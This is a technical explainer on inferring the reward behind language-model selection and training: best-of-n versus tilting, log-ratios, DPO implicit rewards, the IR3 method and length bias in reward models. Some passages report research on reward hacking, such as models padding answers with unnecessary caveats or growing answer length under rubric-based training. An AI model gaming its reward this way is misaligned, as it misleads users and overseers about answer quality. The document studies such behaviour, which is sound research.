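However, *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can identify a quantity that the data alone cannot. If an investigator had good reason to think that the generator writes C less than half the time, they could rule out both rows in which C ranks lowest. The conclusion would be only as reliable as that reason, and collecting more outputs would not make it more reliable.

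In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe a Bayesian method for inferring a distribution over the possible rewards behind a language model's training, and for reducing the ambiguity with successive rounds of data. The method needs more than final outputs, because each item of data pairs an answer from the trained model with an answer to the same prompt from the original model, before the reward changed its behaviour. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed encoder.

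### Data that break the tie

Evidence from outside the final choices helps show which part is responsible. Xing illustrates this with an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between pairs of tilted bars. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference between the bars, while the time a person took to choose carried 0.035 bits. For a generator and selector, four kinds of data can help.

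*Samples from the generator* directly measure one of the two unknowns. In the table, the generator writes C 20% of the time in the true account and 87.7% in the reversed one. Twenty samples would contain about four Cs under the true account and 17 or 18 under the reversed one, so even a small test would distinguish the two. The samples must come from the same generator with the same prompt and settings. The selection rule determines how much we can then learn about the selector's scoring by comparing these samples with the final outputs.

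*Logged candidate sets* record the generator's samples and the selector's choice among them. The selector ranks each winner at least as high as every answer it beat. C wins against at least one different answer in 59% of the sets in the true account but never in the reversed account, so a single such record would rule out the reversed account, even without the scores.

When the sets are hidden, repeated choices can partly substitute for seeing them. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows that, under certain statistical conditions, three or more choices by the same person from the same hidden set can reveal both the sets and the preferences. Asking a chat system the same question three times wouldn't normally meet these conditions, because the system would draw new candidates each time.

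*Outputs at several known values of n* help because the generator stays the same while the amount of selection changes. Suppose the investigator also sees the system's outputs at n = 2, which are 25% A, 39% B and 36% C. If C ranks lowest, the generator must write C 60% of the time, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The best-of-4 outputs implied 87.7%, so C cannot rank lowest. Only the ranking A, B, C, from lowest to highest, gives the same generator at both values of n. Under tilting, outputs at two known values of β help in a similar way. Dividing one distribution by the other cancels the generator and leaves a factor that depends only on the scores.

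Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a comparable result for agents that act optimally. An observer who watches the same agent in a few well-chosen environments can recover its reward except for its scale and an added constant. Changing n, by contrast, reveals only the selector's ranking of the answers. Changing n also fails as a method if the developer changes the generator at the same time, for instance by making its answers more varied when n is larger.

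*One selector used with several generators* helps only if the investigator knows something about the generators. If all of them are unknown, any ranking still fits, because the n-th root gives a suitable generator for each system separately. Knowing just one generator can be enough, because the investigator can compare it with its system's outputs to find the selector's ranking, then use that ranking to work out the other generators from their systems' outputs. If several generators are known, the investigator can also check whether the same ranking fits every system. Experiments that swap one part while holding the other fixed are based on this idea.

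## How much of the selector's reward can be recovered by comparing the system with its generator?

An investigator can compare samples from the full system with samples from the generator alone, but how much this reveals about the selector depends on the selection rule. Under exponential tilting, the comparison recovers the selector's scores on each prompt, up to an unknown scale and an added constant. Under best-of-n, it recovers only how each answer ranks among the answers this generator tends to write, and that rank can change with the generator even if the selector stays the same.

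### Tilting: scores up to a scale and a constant

An answer's *log-ratio* is the logarithm of its probability under the system divided by its probability under the generator. Its average over the system's outputs is the KL divergence, but the values for individual answers carry far more information. Taking logarithms in the tilting formula gives, for an answer y to a prompt x,

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

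The log-ratio is β times the reward, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Researchers often call 1/β the temperature. The investigator usually knows neither β nor Z(x), but subtracting one answer's log-ratio from that of another answer to the same prompt removes the constant and leaves β times the difference in their rewards.

The sign of the difference still shows which answer the selector scored higher. An investigator can also recover the relative size of two gaps, and could find that C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A. If the system uses the same β for every prompt, gaps can be compared across prompts too. This could show, for example, that adding a caveat raises the score three times as much for a medical question as for one about South Africa.

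As with attention in Xing's model, the investigator can't determine the size of a reward gap without knowing β. The investigator also can't tell whether the selector scored an answer to one prompt higher than an answer to another, because each prompt has its own constant, log Z. A single log-ratio is also easy to misread, because a good answer can have a negative one if its competitors are better. The log-ratio is negative whenever βr is below log Z, and Z is large when the generator often writes high-scoring answers.

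### Best-of-n: rank among the generator's answers

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the logarithm of the earlier ratio formula is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)} = \log n + (n-1)\log F(y),$$

where F(y) is the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than y. The selector's scores appear only through F. If the investigator knows n, they can solve for F and get each answer's exact percentile. With n = 4, for instance, a log-ratio of −0.69 belongs to an answer of median score.

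An output's percentile depends on what else the generator produces. In the A, B, C example, B fills the 50th to 80th percentiles of the original generator's outputs but the 20th to 50th of the reversed generator's. With the same selector, best-of-4 therefore raised B from 30% to 34.7% in the first system and cut it from 30% to 6.1% in the second. B's log-ratio is +0.15 in the first and about −1.6 in the second.

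Under tilting, B's log-ratio can also change when the generator changes, because Z changes. Tilting and best-of-n differ in the gaps between the answers' log-ratios, which the table shows for best-of-4 and for tilting with β = 1 and scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Method | Generator's shares of A, B, C | Log-ratio of A | B | C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
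| Tilting | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −1.55 | −0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −2.08 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 2.23 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −4.83 | −1.59 | 0.63 | 3.23 | 2.22 |

Under tilting, the gaps equal the true differences in score with either generator. Under best-of-4, both the gaps and their proportions change with the generator. An investigator who wrongly assumed tilting would conclude from the first system that the selector's reward puts much more weight on avoiding A than on getting C rather than B, and from the second that the two weights are closer to equal. Only the order of the answers is the same in both systems.

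Best-of-n also makes differences among good answers hard to see. At n = 4, the log-ratios of answers at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles differ by less than 0.03, while those at the 1st and 10th differ by 6.9. The selector's scores might have differed greatly within the first pair and barely within the second.

The overall spread of log-ratios doesn't help recover the reward either, because with continuous scores it depends only on n, just as the KL divergence does. All the information about the selector is in *which* answers have high log-ratios.

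Tilting can still approximate best-of-n fairly well, as it did for the very long answers that Yang and colleagues studied. But you can't tell from the log-ratios whether it does, because a tilting model with the log-percentile reward that Sessa and colleagues derived will fit best-of-n data perfectly.

### Direct preference optimisation and implicit rewards

The tilting formula also underlies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Developers start with a reference model and a set of answer pairs in which annotators marked the better one. Rearranging the tilting formula expresses any reward as a log-ratio:

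$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x).$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and training adjusts the model until its log-ratios are higher for the preferred answers. The model's log-ratio, multiplied by the temperature 1/β, then serves as an *implicit reward*. (Papers on DPO usually write β for this temperature.) An ordinary, explicit reward model instead has a separate component that outputs a score.

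*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data, with the same loss and from the same starting models. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the paraphrased disagreements.

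Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward responds to training. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward rises only if the model makes the answer's exact tokens more probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so making one wording more probable can make another with the same meaning less probable.

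With more realistic data, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. The team trained both implicit and explicit rewards on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences about chat answers, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were generally less accurate than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, and somewhat less accurate on ordinary test answers. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for these models, the implicit rewards did as well or better. Their weakness therefore seems to be a reliance on surface wording rather than a general failure to transfer.

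This limits what an investigator can infer from a trained model. If "I agree" has a high log-ratio and "That's my view too" has a low one, the annotators may have disliked the second wording, or they may never have seen it. An untrained best-of-n system doesn't have this problem, because the selector scores each wording directly and the log-ratio follows from those scores.

Log-ratios computed on supplied examples can also reveal preferences that don't show in the model's outputs. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the better route visited every point once and returned to its start. The log-ratio was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model couldn't generate a correct route itself. This can happen because training can make a correct route many times more probable and still leave it too improbable to appear.

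### Which words did the selector reward?

The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, but the token values don't reliably show which words the selector rewarded if the model was trained on judgments of complete answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training constrains only the total, and many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit equally well. Gao, Chen and colleagues used token scores to locate errors in step-by-step solutions. Two standard kinds of implicit reward got F1 scores (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 27.8 and 25.4 out of 100, while a version they trained to judge partial answers got 39.1.

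Even with exact tilting and exact log-ratios, token scores would be hard to interpret because they depend on the generator's habits. In Chen and colleagues' work on robots that choose a sequence of actions, the log-ratio gives an action's long-run value relative to the value of the robot's current situation, not the immediate reward. The same applies to text. If the selector rewards caveats, a comma after "Cyril Ramaphosa" may have a high log-ratio because this generator usually follows the comma with a caveat. The same comma might have a low log-ratio if the generator went on to describe Ramaphosa's career instead.

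### IR³: recovering a reward from samples

Computing a log-ratio directly requires the probability of each answer under both models. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with *contrastive inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses only samples from a model before and after reinforcement learning to estimate the reward that explains the change.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and K answers from the original, with K = 4 by default. It then trains a separate network, which gives each answer a score R, to pick out the trained model's answer. The loss for one such set is

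$$-\log \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j^-)}},$$

where y⁺ is the trained model's answer and the y⁻ are the original model's. The loss is small when y⁺ has a much higher score than the others.

This works because of a cancellation. Suppose someone shuffles the K + 1 answers and asks how likely it is that answer i came from the trained model. If it did, the probability of drawing this set is the trained model's probability of answer i times the original model's probabilities of all the rest. That product equals the original model's probabilities of *all* the answers, multiplied together, times the ratio of the two models' probabilities for answer i. The first factor is the same whichever answer came from the trained model, so it cancels:

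$$P(i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{w(y_i)}{\sum_j w(y_j)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)}.$$

Under tilting, w(y) is e^{βr(y)}/Z, and Z also cancels, so nobody has to compute it. A network that predicts these probabilities perfectly has learned βr plus a constant for each prompt, which Beigi and colleagues prove is arbitrary. Their derivation drops the temperature partway through, so the scale of r is also unknown unless β is known.

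To test the method, the researchers trained a Llama-2-7B model with each of five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the real ones. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but the detailed results are a little lower, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The recovered and real rewards put two answers in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases. These measures ignore scale, so they are fair tests of what the method can recover.

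Accuracy depended more on the amount of data than on the number of contrasting answers, K. For the reward model with the best results, the rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off. Raising K from 1 to 16 increased it only from 0.86 to 0.90.

The team also used the recovered rewards to train new models from the original one. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of models trained with the real rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is good evidence that the recovered reward captures what mattered for that starting model, but much weaker evidence about a different generator, whose answers might vary in ways that the first generator's never did.

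The method assumes that training reached its ideal result, the tilted distribution. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows what that requires. For any model q,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \text{generator}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \text{tilted})\Big).$$

Training tries to maximise the left side. The right side is highest only when q equals the tilted distribution, so any model that falls short of the maximum differs from that distribution, and the log-ratio includes this difference as well as the reward. For example, if the reward model gives high scores to short answers with a caveat, but the generator never wrote one during training, the trained model won't have learned to write them and the recovered reward may show no preference for them. The experiments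 used the kind of training that the theory describes, with a single known reward. A released chat model has usually been through several stages of training, and comparing it with an early version would attribute their combined effect to one reward.

Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, and look for features that contribute unusually much on examples of reward hacking. In models that padded their answers, they found 22 such features, five of which responded to unnecessary caveats. But they chose the kinds of hacking in advance, and the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each. It can help explain a fault that developers already suspect, but is less suited to finding an unexpected one.

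*Learning from Failures* (2025), another version of inverse reinforcement learning for language models, criticises methods that treat all preference pairs alike and gives failures a special role in learning the reward. It aims to reconstruct the reward more precisely, but the scale and constant remain unknown.

### The same loss on best-of-n data

The cancellation in IR³'s proof holds for any two distributions, even if neither is a tilted version of the other, so the ideal network always learns their log-ratio plus a constant. If the "trained model" were really a best-of-n system, the method would still return a plausible reward, but that reward would be a function of each answer's percentile.

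In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs made of a best-of-n winner and a separate sample from the generator, which is the IR³ loss with K = 1. They prove that the learned reward equals the log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, and that it ranks answers in the same order as the selector. The gap in learned reward between two answers grows roughly in proportion to n, and it also grows with the share of the generator's answers that score between them.

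In the A, B, C example, the loss would return the best-of-4 gaps in the table above, which are wider with the reversed generator. Drawing eight answers from the original generator instead of four would also widen the gaps, to 4.25 and 2.03. An investigator comparing these three systems might think that two of them had selectors with much stronger preferences, although all three use the same selector. Rank correlation with the selector's true scores wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the ranking is correct in all three systems.

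The result changes if the losing answer comes from the same candidate set as the winner, as it would in a developer's logs. The winner then beats the loser every time, so the network can always reduce its loss by moving their scores further apart. Pukdee and colleagues show that the gaps would grow forever without a limit on the scores, so their final size depends on the network and how long it trained. With bounded scores, the result approaches the log-ratio as n grows. Logged sets are therefore strong evidence of how the selector ranks answers, but training with this loss can't recover how strongly it prefers one to another. If the logs include the selector's scores, those show the strength of its preferences directly.

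### Estimating the log-ratio in practice

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so an investigator can't estimate their probabilities by counting. Some providers report token probabilities, but models accessed through an API typically return only the text (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*). Even full access to the generator's probabilities wouldn't directly give the system's probabilities, because a best-of-n selector chooses among finished answers.

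Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this problem when the selector can be run. They sample answers from the generator, score them, and count how many score below the answer of interest. That count estimates the answer's percentile, which determines the ratio. Because the method uses the selector's scores, it can't discover an unknown reward, but it can show how strongly a known selector favours a particular answer from a particular generator.

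With a small pool of sampled answers, the best-of-4 formula can noticeably overestimate the ratio on average, because cubing a noisy number inflates its mean. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers score below the one of interest. The formula then gives 4 × 0.9³, or 2.92. Schweisthal and colleagues instead take every group of three from the pool and count the groups that the answer would beat. Here it beats 84 of 120, which gives a ratio of 4 × 84/120, or 2.8. This estimate is correct on average for any pool of at least three answers.

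Taking the logarithm introduces an error in the other direction. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) estimates log F from samples and notes that the estimate is biased but approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. The bias is downward and is worst for bad answers. For an answer at the 1st percentile, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 sampled answers scores lower, in which case the estimate is the logarithm of zero.

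Any method based on samples gives the least evidence about the answers that the selector most strongly rejects, because the system rarely returns them. With the reversed generator, best-of-4 returns A only 0.16% of the time. An investigator who collected 500 outputs would have a 45% chance of seeing no A, and in that case couldn't tell a log-ratio of −4.8 from one of −10.

Stronger selection makes this worse because, as n grows, the winners cluster near the top of the ranking and the data contain fewer comparisons that bear on middling answers. In a simulation with 131,072 training pairs, Pukdee and colleagues found that rewards learned from best-of-8 winners ranked test answers up to 10 percentage points less accurately than those learned from best-of-2. With little data, the larger n did better because its wider gaps were easier to learn. In a test with real chat prompts, the smaller n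 did not overtake the larger one.

Rare answers remain a problem even when the probabilities are exact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) computed log-ratios between language models for every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Many of the extreme values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would produce. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion under one model to one in a billion under the other, its log-ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a word that rises from 20% to 40%.

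Their repair is the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*, which multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. The junk token's score is now almost zero, while the word that doubled from 20% to 40% scores 0.21. To check the measure, the team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "tradition", and then tried to recover the words by comparing it with the original model. The mixture-weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words highest when the test used the training prompt format. Three of the seven alternatives did too, and the team chose this one partly because it worked better when the format differed. Swapping the two models also reverses its ranking.

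The weighting makes the reward harder to recover. A word that rises from 0.1% to 1% has a log-ratio of 2.3, so under tilting the selector scored it well above the word that doubled, but its weighted score is only 0.013. The measure no longer ranks answers by the selector's preferences. It finds the largest visible changes in the outputs, which depend on what the generator already tended to write.

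Any difference between two models also appears in the log-ratio as reward, even if no reward caused it. Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma and found that the implied reward strongly favoured "Freedom" over "Love", although neither model was trained from the other. Similarly, if an investigator used the wrong version of a generator, any difference between that version and the right one would count as the selector's preference.

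Even the weighted measure is of little use for whole answers, because every text has a tiny probability. The practical alternative is to compare how often a feature, such as a caveat, appears in the generator's answers and in the system's. If it appears in 25% of the generator's answers and 50% of the system's, the log-ratio is 0.69, and a few hundred samples of each are enough to estimate it well. However, the selector may again have been scoring something that tends to accompany the feature.

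## Are long answers the selector's doing or the generator's?

Length is a useful test case because software can count it exactly and researchers have studied it for years. Anyone with logged candidate sets can use a simple formula to measure how much length selection adds on average. It is harder to find out whether the selector rewards length itself or something that long answers tend to contain.

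### How much length does selection add?

Let L(y) be the length of answer y. As before, let w(y) be the answer's probability under the system divided by its probability under the generator. The system's average length is then the generator's average with each answer's length multiplied by its weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{system}}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[w\,L].$$

The weights average 1 over the generator's answers, because the system's probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting the generator's average length therefore leaves a covariance:

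$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{system}}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[w\,L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[w]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[L] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{generator}}(w, L).$$

The covariance is positive if selection makes long answers more common and negative if it makes them rarer. It is zero if the weights are unrelated to length or all answers are equally long. The identity holds exactly for best-of-n, tilting and any other rule that chooses among finished answers.

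Suppose A, B and C in the earlier example are 50, 100 and 200 words long. The generator's answers then average 95 words and the best-of-4 outputs average 156, so selection adds 61 words.

For longer answers, a normal distribution makes the calculation easy. Suppose the scores and lengths of the generator's answers to a prompt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and that the lengths have a standard deviation of 80 tokens. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, 0.3 × 80 = 24 tokens longer than average. With n = 16, the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selection adds

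$$0.3 \times 80 \times 1.77 \approx 42 \text{ tokens}.$$

If the generator's answers average 300 tokens and the system's average 342, the generator accounts for 300 of those tokens and selection for the other 42. Selection would add about 25 tokens with n = 4 and 56 with n = 64. A selector that scored answers purely by length would have a correlation of 1 between score and length and would add 141 tokens at n = 16, the most any selector could add with that many candidates from this generator.

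The 42-token increase depends on the generator as well as the selector. If the generator's lengths varied half as much and the correlation stayed the same, selection would add only 21 tokens.

### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trains the generator instead of picking among its answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to open-ended questions, labeled with human preferences; Stack has technical questions, labeled using upvotes; and RLCD has conversations, labeled automatically.

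They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives the average length of each system's answers and how often simulated annotators preferred them to the starting model's.

| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
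| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Trained with a reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Trained with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Longest of eight | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the trained reward models. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than length-only training did, but they won less often. Length-only training therefore also changed something else that the annotators liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

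To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range. Within those ranges, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is shaky because the trained model's answers were so long that few fell in the same ranges as the starting model's. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained.

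Singhal and colleagues then looked for the cause. Changes to the training procedure, such as a stronger KL penalty or dropping very long answers, usually reduced the growth in length, but answers still ended up longer than the starting model's. Changing the reward model's data could do more. On Stack, they balanced the preference pairs so that longer answers did not win more often. Answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and annotators preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. They concluded that reward models were the main source of the growth.

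This is good evidence against blaming the training algorithm, but balancing didn't work everywhere. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation, but the reward model then chose the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

The reward models had also exaggerated a fairly weak preference for length in the data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet the trained reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. Its most confident predictions were mostly on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter one was.

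Training can lengthen answers more than selection can, because it isn't limited to lengths that the generator already produces. Under the normal model, best-of-8 adds the correlation multiplied by the amount that choosing the longest of eight would add. On WebGPT that is 0.72 × 41, or about 30 tokens. Reinforcement learning added 130 tokens, far more than the 41 from choosing the longest of eight.

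### Measurements within candidate sets

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation in the formula must be calculated within each candidate set. Pooling across prompts can mislead. If essay prompts get long answers with high scores and factual prompts get short answers with low scores, score and length rise together in the pooled data even if the selector ignores length within every set. The covariance identity avoids this because the weights average 1 for every prompt, so differences between prompts add nothing to the covariance.

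*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between the reward model's score and length across 4,000 outputs from a single generator. The correlation doesn't show how much longer answers would get if the reward model selected them.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of correlation. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and five reward models scored them. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 with prompts pooled but only 0.10 within candidate sets. With n = 64 and a standard deviation of 80 tokens, a correlation of 0.32 would imply that selection adds about 60 tokens, while 0.10 would imply about 19.

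The same mistake can undermine a correction for length. Fein and colleagues tested an existing method that estimates the effect of length across prompts and subtracts it from the scores. It cut the average pooled correlation to 0.04, but the average correlation within sets was 0.12, slightly larger than before. Three of the five reward models had tended to choose longer answers, and after the correction they tended to choose shorter ones.

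*PIKA* (2025), a paper on building training data, reports that a reward model chose the longest of five answers 30.8% of the time across 5,000 prompts. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right, but a selector that ignored length would have chosen the longest only 20% of the time. Under the normal model, a correlation of about 0.3 within sets would produce the observed rate, so length was still noticeably associated with the choice.

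The paper also found that chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. To measure how much length selection added, one would instead compare the chosen answer's length with the average length of all five answers, including the chosen one.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with a penalty for giving long and short answers different distributions of scores, then had each model rank 50 answers to each prompt. The stronger the penalty, the shorter the answers near the top. Since the models ranked the same kind of candidates, the change must have come from the selector.

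### Does the selector reward length itself?

A positive covariance shows that selection lengthens the outputs, but the selector may be rewarding something correlated with length, such as correctness. Researchers test for a preference for length itself by rewriting an answer to be longer while trying to keep everything else the same.

Fein and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution from a Llama model, then asked the same model to make the correct one much wordier. This raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. A reward model unaffected by verbosity should score the correct solution above the incorrect one as often after the rewrite as before.

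The table shows how often each reward model did so, together with its correlation between score and length within sets of 64 ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Correct solution ranked higher, original | Correct solution ranked higher, wordier | Correlation within sets, mathematics | Correlation within sets, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.297 | 0.168 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.030 | −0.061 |
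| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.022 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 | 0.088 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance on the original solutions but chose the correct one 84% of the time after it was rewritten to be wordier. The four newer models were less likely to choose the correct solution after the rewrite. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

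The rewrite results don't reliably predict how a selector treats long answers in a real candidate set. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised the wordier solutions, yet in chat it tended to score longer answers higher. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop after the rewrite, but its scores had almost no correlation with length among ordinary mathematics answers. This is probably because the rewrites added words without much content, while a naturally longer answer may cover more of the question.

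The wording of a rewrite can also affect its score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too. In one example, a film review full of typos had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the original opening, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the improvement had come from the corrected spelling.

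Their solution is to rewrite every answer twice. To measure the effect of length on the reward, they would shorten a long answer, lengthen the result, and compare the two rewrites. Because both have been through the rewriter, its other changes tend to cancel. This works if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of length.

With this method, Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They argue that much of the reported length bias may come from the simple comparison. The mathematics test above could have the same problem, because it compared original solutions with solutions that had been rewritten once. Part of the newer models' drop may therefore be a reaction to the rewriter's style.

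Sometimes a selector is right to choose the longer answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judges favoured the longer one, Claude leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. But when the shorter answer had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. A selector that favours longer answers in a particular candidate set could therefore be choosing them because they are complete.

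Length may also affect a reward model's score more for short answers than for long ones. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to predict a reward model's score from token count alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. If the curve held among answers to the same prompt, the selector would make outputs longer when the generator wrote 20 to 100 tokens, but would hardly change their length when it wrote 150 to 300. However, the curve pools different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts get long answers.

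Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the predictions, and retrained the small network as the scores changed. They compared this reward model with three others by having each pick the best of eight answers from the same generator. With a generator based on Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model's choices averaged 148 tokens and the corrected model's 125. With one based on Gemma2-9B, the averages were 179 and 123.

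The generator's average length cancels when we subtract one system's average from the other's. The ordinary selector therefore added 23 more tokens than the corrected one in the first case, and 56 more in the second. To know how much of the 148 or 179 tokens came from the generator, we'd also need the average length of the unselected answers.

Fitting a curve instead of a straight line helped only slightly. The straight-line version produced even shorter answers and did almost as well in length-adjusted comparisons judged by GPT-4.

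### Length that is already in the generator

A generator already trained on preferences may write long answers before any selection takes place. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model whose answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 as it was trained against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that required something to be present, although the study did not establish that this caused the growth.

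If a developer used the trained model as the generator in a best-of-n system, the covariance identity would attribute all 5,778 characters to the generator, even if an earlier reward model caused most of them. The identity measures how much each part of the current system contributes to length, but it doesn't explain how the generator came to write long answers.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how large this difference can be. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of eight answers from the Qwen generator, the selected answers averaged 148 tokens. When the researchers instead used the reward model's judgments to train the generator with DPO, the trained generator's answers averaged 254 tokens.

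A selector can also have a strong preference for length that doesn't show in the outputs. If every candidate is 400 tokens long, the covariance is zero whatever the selector rewards. If lengths varied by only 5 tokens, the selector in the worked example would add fewer than 3 tokens instead of 42. Something similar may have happened in the Stack experiments, where the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length. Such a preference could become visible if a developer switched to a generator whose answers vary more in length.

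### Which observations would settle it?

Suppose users want answers of about 200 tokens, but the system in the worked example gives them answers averaging 342. The developer has logs for 1,000 prompts, with all 16 candidates for each. The average length of all the candidates estimates the generator's average, so the developer doesn't need to sample separately. If the candidates average 300 tokens and the winners 342, the generator accounts for 100 of the 142 unwanted tokens and selection for the other 42. With this much data, the estimate of 42 would have a standard error of only two or three tokens.

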